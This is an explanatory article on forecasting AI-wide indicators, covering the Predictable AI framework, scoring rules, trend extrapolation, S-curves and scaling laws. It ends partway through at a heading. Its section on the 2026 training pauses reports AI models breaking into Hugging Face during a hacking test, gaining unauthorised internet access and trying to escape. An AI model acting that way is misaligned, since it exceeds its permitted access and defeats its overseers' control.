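# Forecasting indicators of future AI ecosystems

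## AI ecosystems, indicators and what makes a forecast good

Forecasting indicators of future AI ecosystems means predicting figures that describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole rather than the behaviour of one product. An AI ecosystem here consists of the AI systems in use at a given time, the people who use them, the tasks they use them for and the relations among all of these. An indicator is a figure that describes such an ecosystem, such as the top score on a test, the share of firms that use AI or the number of accidents in a year. Governments and companies want these forecasts because they commit money and write rules years before they can see the results.

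A civil servant planning two years ahead would like to know how capable the best AI model will be by then, what share of firms will use AI, and how many serious incidents will be recorded, but she has little to go on. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) observe that people trying to govern AI often lack the information to see where they should intervene, and they list predicting future developments and impacts as an open problem. In the British government, GO-Science instead offers five scenarios up to 2030. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* begins with a list of unknowns, including the abilities, ownership and safety of the leading models and how the public and companies will use them.

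Scenarios help a planner test a policy against several possible futures. A forecast commits its author to a probability, or a range with a probability attached, for a figure that people can later check, so they can judge how good the forecast was.

### Three families of indicators

Capability indicators address the question about the best model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date. Benchmarks eventually become saturated, meaning that the top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. Forecasting next year's score is then easy but of little use. Researchers therefore also use the task horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Many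 capability forecasts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because a developer can choose that number before the model exists.

Adoption indicators measure the use of AI through figures such as the share of firms with AI in their operations, the number of people who open a chatbot each week, and the revenue of companies that sell access. The word "use" can cover very different things. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has handed its billing to an AI system may both count as users, and a forecast can miss badly just because the wording of the underlying survey changed.

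Most harm indicators are counts of events. The number of recorded incidents equals the amount of use in which harm could occur (the exposure), times the rate of harm per unit of use, times the share of harmful events that enter a public record (the reporting rate). If use doubles and journalists and regulators also catch twice the share of harmful events, the count quadruples even though the rate of harm per use hasn't changed. Public incident databases give forecasters the count but rarely the other quantities.

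The planner's questions are still too vague to forecast. "How capable" needs a named benchmark, "use AI" needs a named survey and the wording of its question, and "serious incident" needs a database and a threshold. Each question also needs a date.

### The Predictable AI framework

*Predictable artificial intelligence*, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, gives a formal account of the subject. It first circulated in 2023, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. The paper defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key "validity indicators" of present and future AI ecosystems. Validity is its general word for how well things turn out, whether that means correct answers, safe journeys or satisfied users. The definition is deliberately wide, covering everything from whether a chatbot will answer one query correctly to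 the state of the entire field several years ahead.

They write the ecosystem at time t as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of parts:

Eₜ = ⟨Iₜ, Sₜ, Uₜ, Rₜ⟩

I is the set of task instances, which are particular cases of a task. For example, "712 + 123" is an instance of addition. S is the set of AI systems, U is the set of users, and R is the set of relations, which specifies which user brings which instance to which system. The relations are important for a forecast about the whole field because two worlds could have the same systems and users but differ in who uses which system for what purpose.

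A forecaster at time t knows, at best, the history H, which consists of every ecosystem up to now, past outputs, and past values of the indicator. The forecaster estimates p(Vₜ₊ₕ | H), the probability of each possible value of the indicator V after a lead time h, given that history. Zhou and colleagues include two sources of randomness. Systems and users may behave in different ways, so the history could have been different. The indicator may also vary for the same history, especially when people assess or report the outcome. This reporting noise is low for a benchmark with an automatic scorer and high for an incident count.

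From these parts they build two quantities. Expected validity is the average value of V over all the histories that could occur, and it is the thing that AI developers ordinarily try to raise. Unpredictability, written Q, is the quantity for forecasters:

Q = min over p̂ in F(b) of the average of S( p̂(Vₜ₊ₕ | H), v )

The unpredictability of an ecosystem is the lowest average penalty reached by any predictor in a family F that somebody could build within a budget b of computing power, memory, time or data. Each predictor p̂ uses the history to assign a probability to each value of the indicator. When the value v occurs, a scoring rule S turns the forecast and the outcome into a penalty, where lower is better. This penalty is then averaged over histories and outcomes.

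Unpredictability in this sense depends on who is predicting and with what means. A richer model may capture a pattern that no straight line can fit, so the same series can have a high Q for one family of predictors and a low Q for another. A poor track record doesn't prove that Q is high. A forecaster's average error gives only an upper bound on Q for their family, since another member may do better. Zhou and colleagues sort predictors into humans, AI systems that estimate their own chance of success, and separate models trained on past results. For questions about the field as a whole, they point to expert questionnaires, extrapolations and crowds of forecasters, and they regard prediction markets as underexplored.

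The average penalty is harder to estimate for larger ecosystems. A car company can estimate it directly from thousands of journeys, but AI has had only one history. Forecasters therefore have to average over many dates, indicators or questions, which are not independent because one surprising model can affect all of them in the same month. A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, an effect called reflexivity. For example, a forecast of rising incidents may prompt a rule that prevents them. Zhou and colleagues list such causal loops among the open theoretical questions, and their formula has no separate term for them.

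### Six cars with the same average

The framework's main illustration separates performance from predictability, which are easy to confuse. In it, six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, each have an average validity of 62.5% over the same range of journeys, which vary in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. A buyer who looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer any of the systems.

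System A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability, can predict A's results well from that feature alone, and B's from fog alone. For C and D, it needs both features. The failures of E and F follow no pattern that a simple function of the two features could capture, and perhaps no pattern at all. In the formula, Q is low for A with a budget of one feature, falls for C only when the budget rises to two, and stays high for E under any small model of this type.

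An owner of car A can act on this by taking it on straight roads and leaving it at home for the mountains, but the owner of car E, which has the same average, can't tell in advance which trips will go well. Zhou and colleagues call the usable region the validity envelope and define it as the largest part of the distribution of cases in which average validity is at least ω and the prediction penalty is at most σ. They conclude that, all else being equal, people should prefer the more predictable system, and they would also put predictability ahead of performance as a goal for the field. That stronger claim is harder to accept as it stands, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. They concede this and recommend a trade-off between validity and predictability.

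Zhou and colleagues illustrate the point with another example, a system that routes customer complaints to one of five departments. They define predictability here as the chance that the best predictor correctly anticipates whether the router will be right. A router that is always right and a router that is always wrong both get a predictability of 1. They give 0.20 for a router that picks a department at random and 0.70 for one that always picks a department that should get 15% of the complaints. These two figures do not fit the definition, because a predictor that answered "wrong" every time would be correct 80% of the time about the random router and 85% of the time about the constant one. The example is therefore most useful for its two extreme cases.

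The analogy also has a limit for the planner. The owner of car A can refuse journeys on which she expects failure, but nobody can avoid 2028 just because its indicators are hard to predict. A forecast for the ecosystem as a whole therefore has to cover the hard-to-predict cases too.

### Scoring a forecast

The penalty S should be a proper scoring rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Such a rule encourages forecasters to be careful and honest. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, but the Predictable AI framework treats lower scores as better, as does most recent work according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Readers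 who compare forecasting results should check which convention each source uses.

The best-known proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the Brier score with a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. A forecaster who knows the bias and forecasts 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the coin lands heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it lands tails, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No forecaster can average a lower score on this coin without information about individual tosses. The 0.21 comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of study removes. Better forecasting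 can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or a poor model.

If the true probability is p, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from the coin's randomness, and no forecast can reduce it. The second is the penalty for misjudging the coin's probability. It is zero only when f = p, which is why the rule rewards honesty. The table gives the expected penalty for four forecasts under the Brier score, log loss (another proper rule, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) and the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

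| Forecast for heads | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, though it looks like the more natural measure. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 1.

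Because of this floor, a raw Brier score means little without the score that a simple forecast, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", would have earned on the same questions. A score of 0.21 is the best expected score possible on this coin, but it is poor on a question whose answer everyone already knows. A single resolved question is also weak evidence of skill. On one toss, a forecaster who says 0.9 beats one who says 0.7 whenever the coin lands heads, which happens 70% of the time, but the overconfident forecaster falls behind over many tosses.

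Many ecosystem indicators are numbers rather than yes-or-no events. For these, a forecaster can give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a given probability. A forecaster is calibrated if the intervals contain the outcome as often as stated, so over many forecasts, 80% intervals should contain it about four times in five. Calibration alone is easy to achieve with wide intervals. The forecast "between 0 and 100% of firms will use AI" is certain to be correct but useless. Among calibrated forecasts, those with narrower intervals are better.

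It takes two years to check a two-year forecast. To avoid the wait, researchers run a backtest, in which they build the forecast using only data up to some past date and compare it with what followed. A backtest overstates accuracy when the person who chose the method already knew what happened. It also does not protect against a structural break, a change in the process behind a series that makes its past a poor guide to its future.

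Planners need forecasts that are useful as well as accurate. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993), an essay about weather forecasting, distinguishes consistency, the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes; quality, the match between forecasts and observations; and value, the benefit to decision-makers of using the forecast. A proper scoring rule measures quality and gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but value depends on the decision being made. A very accurate forecast for a saturated benchmark may not affect any decision, while a rough forecast of incident numbers could help a regulator decide how many investigators to hire.

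### Granularity, lead time and systems that do not exist yet

Forecasts about AI differ along several dimensions, and a good record on one kind of forecast is little evidence of skill at another. One dimension is granularity, the size of the thing forecast, which can be one answer by one system, a benchmark average over thousands of answers, or an aggregate over many systems and users. Coarser forecasts are often easier, just as it is feasible to predict whether a car will arrive safely but not every turn of the steering wheel on the way. Zhou and colleagues note that rare events are an exception, because modelling them takes more than extrapolating an average. This exception applies to serious incidents if, as we hope, they are rare.

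Lead time ranges from almost nothing, when a filter screens a prompt before a model answers it, to years. Zhou and colleagues note that the trends people follow over long lead times tend to be large-scale, such as the computing power or energy that AI as a whole consumes. The evidence available to a predictor also depends on whether the system exists yet. If it has seen a thousand answers from a model, it can learn patterns in them, but for a model that nobody has trained yet, it has to work from planned features such as size, data and training compute.

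The framework's ten worked examples cover only part of this space. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the earlier version of the article, gives a lead time for each. The lead time is close to zero for three examples: choosing a language model to clean up a piece of data, moderating content, and students judging when to trust a chatbot with homework. It is somewhat longer for a car trip and for a video-game match between teams of AI agents. It is long for the other five, which are the only examples where the earlier version uses the word "forecasting": the accuracy of a company's next large language model, the sales effect of a marketing speech, the quality of a new video generator, the hours that an AI assistant saves a software firm over six months, and a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

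None of these examples addresses the planner's questions. The largest units they cover are a firm, the users of a platform and a class of models that one company might train. Zhou and colleagues say they chose mostly cases with a specific context of use because the change for AI research is clearer there and the benefits are more immediate. Related empirical work also concentrates on individual tasks, including the *Nature* study summarised in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The definition covers the whole field, and the formula applies to it in principle, but the examples do not show that anyone can get a low Q for the whole field.

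Some of the planner's questions also don't fit the notation neatly. The frontier in two years is a maximum over all developers, some of whom may not have started, so she also has to forecast the set S at that date. The share of firms that use AI describes U and R, or who uses which system. It doesn't really measure validity, because a firm can adopt a tool that works badly. Incident counts depend on every part of the tuple and on the people who report the incidents.

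Zhou and colleagues point out that a predictor for single instances can also yield aggregate predictions, but this requires knowing which instances will occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car completes 95% of its journeys on straight roads and 30% on winding ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 62.5%. If its owners start taking holidays in the mountains and winding roads come to make up 80% of journeys, the average drops to 43%, even though the car and the predictor's accuracy on single journeys have not changed. Forecasting the new average would have required forecasting the change in the mix of journeys.

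## How far theory lets a trend be extended

Most forecasts about AI as a whole extend a trend line. The forecaster plots past values of an indicator, usually on a logarithmic scale so that steady percentage growth looks straight, and reads off the value two years ahead. Deciding how wide a prediction interval to put around that value is harder. Research on the costs of older technologies provides a formula for the width, tested on decades of data.

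### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year y changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock nₜ with mean zero and variance σ². The same equation works for log performance, except that the drift is positive rather than negative as it is for costs. Because the model is a random walk, the gain from an unusually good year is permanent, and the forecaster starts from the latest value. An ordinary regression line treats that gain as temporary, so the forecaster expects next year's value to be back on the line.

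To look τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take that latest value and add τ times the estimated drift, which is the average yearly change over the past m years. This forecast can miss because nobody knows the τ shocks still to come. Each has variance σ², so together they contribute τσ². It can also miss because the estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of m yearly changes has variance σ²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ². The total is:

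error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten years of past data, the variance of the forecast error is 1.1σ² at a lead time of one year, 7.5σ² at five years and 20σ² at ten. Future shocks account for nearly all of the variance at one year. At ten years, error in the estimated drift contributes as much as the shocks do, and at longer lead times it contributes more.

Measuring more often doesn't let a forecaster extend a trend much further. Switching from yearly to quarterly data gives four times as many past periods, but also four times as many periods to forecast, and each quarterly shock has a quarter of the variance. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is the same. Quarterly data improve the estimate of σ, the standard deviation of the shocks, but only a longer history improves the estimate of the drift. AI has had dozens of notable models, but they span only a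 few years, which limits how well the drift can be estimated.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. They then backtested it from every possible starting year, using only the five preceding yearly changes to forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated σ so they could pool the errors from technologies as different as milk, transistors and solar panels in one analysis.

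The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce, even after a correction for having to estimate σ. That correction multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is five. Farmer and Lafond attribute the remaining gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their extended model, each year's change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and θ = 0.63 matches the observed errors well.

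Their extended formula, applied to ten past years, gives the variances below. The unit is the variance of a single year's change.

| Lead time | Independent shocks | Autocorrelated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| 10 years | 20 | 35.3 |

Autocorrelation makes almost no difference to forecast error one year ahead. Over longer periods, shocks in the same direction add up instead of cancelling, so a forecaster who has checked a method only at short lead times will draw long-range intervals that are much too narrow.

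For example, the log cost of transistors fell by about 0.50 a year, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.24. For a technology with that trend and volatility, the central forecast five years ahead is a 12-fold improvement. If σ is known and the shocks are independent, the 80% interval runs from 5-fold to 28-fold. With θ = 0.63, it runs from 4-fold to 36-fold. Some improvement is close to certain, but its size can't be predicted to within a factor of two from the trend.

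The test makes the method look better than it would have in real use, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 improving technologies by looking at each complete series. This removed cases such as nuclear power and crude oil, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at long lead times, although the evidence for this bias is weak at lead times up to 11 years, and there is less data beyond that.

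A trend is also harder to extend when the unit it measures changes over time. A kilowatt-hour was the same in 1960 and 2010, but Farmer and Lafond point out that a television set was not, because its quality changed so much. Many AI benchmarks also cap scores at 100%, so a random walk with drift, which has no ceiling, cannot describe them for long.

### When an exponential may be the start of an S-curve

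Growth that slows as it nears a ceiling often follows a logistic curve. Its equation is y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the growing quantity, y′ is its rate of growth, k is the early proportional growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, 1 − y/L is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y reaches half the ceiling, and slows after that.

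The table shows how little we can learn about a trend from its early years. The observed values are invented; they start near 1 and roughly double each year. The other columns show an exponential curve and two logistic curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 200, all fitted to the same five points.

| Year | Observed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
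| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| 6 | | 62 | 60 | 51 |
| 8 | | 244 | 200 | 117 |
| 10 | | 958 | 498 | 170 |

Up to year 4, the three curves stay within about 0.2 of each other, which is no more than their distance from the data. At that point, a ceiling of 200 has slowed growth by only about 8%, which a small amount of noise easily hides. By year 10, the exponential is more than five times as high as the lower logistic curve.

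Better early data would not always show where a trend will level off. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) argue that early data contain a lot of information about an S-curve's growth rate but very little about its ceiling or inflection point. They construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish one ceiling from another. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, some researchers trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

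A forecaster who fits an S-curve anyway tends to predict that growth will slow too soon. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in, and the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Similarly, forecasters predicted an imminent global peak in oil production for decades while production kept rising. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 expected 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total, but the true number was at least ten times as high by the following year.

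Researchers have disagreed about whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had concluded that the task horizon of the best models was growing exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point, 6 June 2025, had already passed. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

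That gap in fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, which lets the few latest models with the longest horizons dominate the comparison. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits minimise different errors. They also say that the data alone cannot rule out either curve, and that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

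The logistic fit put the inflection point in mid-2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at that point, so the fit implied that task horizons would never exceed double their mid-2025 level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's method, still describes an exponential increase in METR's plot up to its last model, Claude Mythos, in May 2026. Eleven months of growth at even the old rate would have nearly tripled the horizon, so the fit's ceiling was too low, as the record of S-curve forecasts would suggest. A logistic curve with a much higher ceiling could still fit everything observed so far.

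Ge and colleagues make a more durable argument with a different model, in which a system's capability is its base ability multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of many such curves, spaced out in time, looks roughly exponential until the last one flattens. On this account, a long exponential trend means that new methods have kept arriving, and it will continue only if they still do. Their fit of this model to METR's data puts the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, a year later than the simpler curve did.

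### Structural breaks in a single history

In the random walk, a structural break is a change in the drift, in the size of the shocks or in their autocorrelation. The error formula assumes none of these change, and a change in the drift harms the forecast most. Suppose the transistor-like technology's drift falls from 0.50 to 0.25 a year just after someone makes a five-year forecast. The forecast will then be too high by 1.25 on the log scale, a factor of 3.5. That error is almost twice the standard deviation given by the formula for independent shocks, and it grows every year.

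Farmer and Lafond did not model the clear breaks in some of their series, but those breaks contributed to the errors they measured, so an interval based on those errors already allows for a typical number of breaks. They conclude that breaks in their data are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, which they could learn only by comparing many histories.

AI provides only one short history from which to estimate how often trends break. Suppose a forecaster counts one structural break in the seven years since 2019 and assumes that breaks occur at random at a constant rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one break every 15 months to one every 280 years or so. The 53 technologies together supply about a thousand yearly observations. If those contained, say, 50 breaks, the interval would narrow to between one every 15 years and one every 27 years.

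Researchers disagree about whether the trend has even one break. METR fitted a single straight line on a log scale to the leading models in its data and reported that it explained 98% of the variation, which suggests no break. Using nearly the same data points, Ge and colleagues see the reasoning models that arrived in September 2024 as a new technology that took over just as the old one was reaching its limits.

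Applying the error rates of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies to AI is better than assuming that no break will ever happen, and the regularity across such different products supports doing so. But AI lies outside the range in which they tested their method. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals and only four are computer hardware. The fastest improver, DNA sequencing, had a drift of 0.84 a year, while an AI trend that doubles every seven months has a drift of about 1.19. Faster technologies in the set also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's intervals are therefore more useful for AI as a minimum width than as an estimate.

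### When averaging helps

A forecaster with only one history might still hope to gain accuracy by averaging, either over many indicators or over many forecasts of the same indicator. Whether this works depends on how far the errors move together. Suppose there are N errors, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If the forecasts' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 100 forecasts cuts the error variance from σ² to 0.01σ². If the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.505σ², about the same as averaging two forecasts with independent errors. Adding another thousand forecasts would barely help, because the variance can never fall below ρσ². The formula also covers only the variation in the errors, so it leaves out any bias the forecasts share, and if every forecast is 20% too high, the average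 will be too.

Averaging therefore works well for errors with local causes. A forecast of one firm's use of AI may fail because its manager resigns, but across thousands of firms such errors largely cancel. Averaging works badly when one cause affects everything, such as a new training method that raises scores on every benchmark or a chip shortage that delays every developer. Errors that different models share because their developers trained them in similar ways also raise ρ. Averaging doesn't directly help with forecasting the frontier either, because a single unexpected model can set it.

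Different forecasting methods can also have highly correlated errors. One study of technology costs, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compares a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily over time, with Wright's law, in which they fall as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would have improved the forecasts little.

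Human forecasters have the same difficulty. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They treat agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. Agreement is stronger evidence only to the extent that this is true, and survey respondents have often read the models and looked at the markets.

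### Forecasts that change the outcome

The forecasts discussed so far do not affect the indicator. When people read a forecast and act on it, their actions can change the outcome, which is called reflexivity. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a published forecast can still come true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their proof. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome after people react to it. A correct public forecast is a fixed point of R, a value P* with R(P*) = P*. If R is continuous and bounded, at least one fixed point exists.

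Suppose, using invented numbers, that 120 serious AI incidents would occur next year if nobody published a forecast, and that for every two incidents in a published forecast, regulators and companies prevent one. If the published forecast is P, the number of incidents is R(P) = 120 − 0.5P. A forecaster who ignores the reaction and publishes 120 will see only 60 incidents. The correct forecast solves P = 120 − 0.5P, which gives P = 80. If the forecaster publishes 80, regulators and companies prevent 40 incidents and 80 occur.

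A forecaster who doesn't know R might find this value by trial and error. If conditions stay the same and each year's forecast equals the previous year's outcome, the forecasts run 120, 60, 90, 75, 82.5 and approach 80. If people react more strongly and prevent three incidents for every two in the forecast, the correct forecast is 48. But a forecaster who starts at 120 then sees no incidents, forecasts 0 the next year, sees 120 incidents, and keeps alternating between forecasts of 120 and 0.

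*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same loop for machine-learning models, such as a bank's model of credit risk. A high predicted risk leads the bank to charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the outcomes it brings about. Retraining on each new round of outcomes converges to such a model when the outcomes are not too sensitive to the predictions and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape. Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge, as in the example of the strong reaction.

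Their work also exposes a weakness in proper scoring rules, which reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They analyse a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. If the chance of heads is 0.70 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5, the honest forecast is 0.722, because publishing it makes the chance of heads 0.722. A forecast of 0.75 makes the chance only 0.725, so it is slightly wrong, but it gets a better expected Brier score (0.2000 against 0.2006) because it makes the outcome more predictable. The title of a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, states the general point: *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. A forecaster with an audience can score well by predicting better or by steering events, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

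Palacio-Vera observes that calculating P* in the 1954 proof requires knowing R, including how many people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

An accurate public forecast may also be impossible if the outcome jumps abruptly as the forecast changes, and policy can easily cause such jumps. Suppose a regulator will halt risky uses of AI if the published forecast is 100 incidents or more, and the halt would cut the number from 120 to 60. A forecast below 100 then leads to 120 incidents, and a forecast of 100 or more leads to 60, so no single number is correct. A more recent paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, claims that accurate prediction is always possible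 however predictions affect the data. But in the regulator's case, a forecaster could only meet a weaker standard, such as matching the outcomes on average over many rounds.

Reflexivity can also make forecasts more accurate. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. A forecast tends to defeat itself in the first group and fulfil itself in the second. Chip makers behaved like the second group. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, and Sarma and colleagues describe how it became a shared plan for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it failed to keep pace. The transistor also shows the most statistically secure improvement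 in Farmer and Lafond's data, so part of that regularity may come from people working to keep a forecast true.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped training powerful models for two weeks, according to the Profile.ru news report *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. Both pauses followed an actual break-in, though they might seem to show AI developers reacting to predictions of danger.

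The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). By then OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the internet and fixed weaknesses that its own AI agents had found while trying to escape.

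A useful test is whether the company would have acted on the forecast alone or on the event alone. Each pause followed an incident within the company's own systems that is enough to explain it. OpenAI no doubt also had expectations about what its next models might do, but nothing in these accounts links either pause to a published forecast. In random-walk terms, the pauses are shocks, or possibly the start of a structural break, and are not evidence about R(P).

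Calls to slow the whole field down are closer to reflexivity, because they usually rest on claims about systems that do not exist yet. Sarma and colleagues list movements for pauses or moratoriums on frontier development among the forces that could hold AI back. They also say that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed AI up. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either. Measuring them would require knowing how AI would have developed if the forecasts had stayed private. A call for a slowdown affects an indicator only once developers or governments act on it.

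The direct effect of the pauses was probably small. If both of them, 25 days in total, had stopped all progress on an indicator that doubles every seven months, it would have ended up about 8% below its trend. That is far too little to notice when a five-year interval spans a factor of five or more. The delay to the largest training run could have a larger effect, but only one company paused in these cases, and its competitors could still advance the frontier.

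## Predicting one model before it is built

Forecasters of AI as a whole have only one history to learn from, but a developer planning a large model can generate as much data as it can afford by training a series of small models with the same method. It measures each one, fits a curve to the results and extends the curve to the planned budget. Some of the most accurate published forecasts about AI come from this approach, though most of them predict a quantity that users never see.

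### Fitting a curve to small runs

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average log loss of those predictions, so it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers measure it on text kept out of the training data. A scaling law is a formula for predicting the loss from the model's size, the amount of training text or the training compute.

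Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made such formulas popular. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and found that loss falls as a power of training compute C:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant, and the line is straight when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent is small, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11%. But the relation held across eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

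Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, they wrote:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because natural text is partly random. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. To find the five constants, a computer starts from many guesses, adjusts each to shrink the gaps between the formula and the measured losses, and keeps the best result. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must be trained on less text. The formula then gives the split between model size and text that minimizes the predicted loss.

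Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models. One of their three methods used nine fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They wanted a forecast for about 190 times that much compute, the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. They predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as much text, would perform better with the same compute. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

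Kaplan and colleagues had earlier fitted equally smooth curves but recommended something different. For ten times as much computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Part of the difference came from the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. A scaling law only covers the training method used in the small runs, and a flaw in that method carries over to the large model.

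### The GPT-4 forecasts

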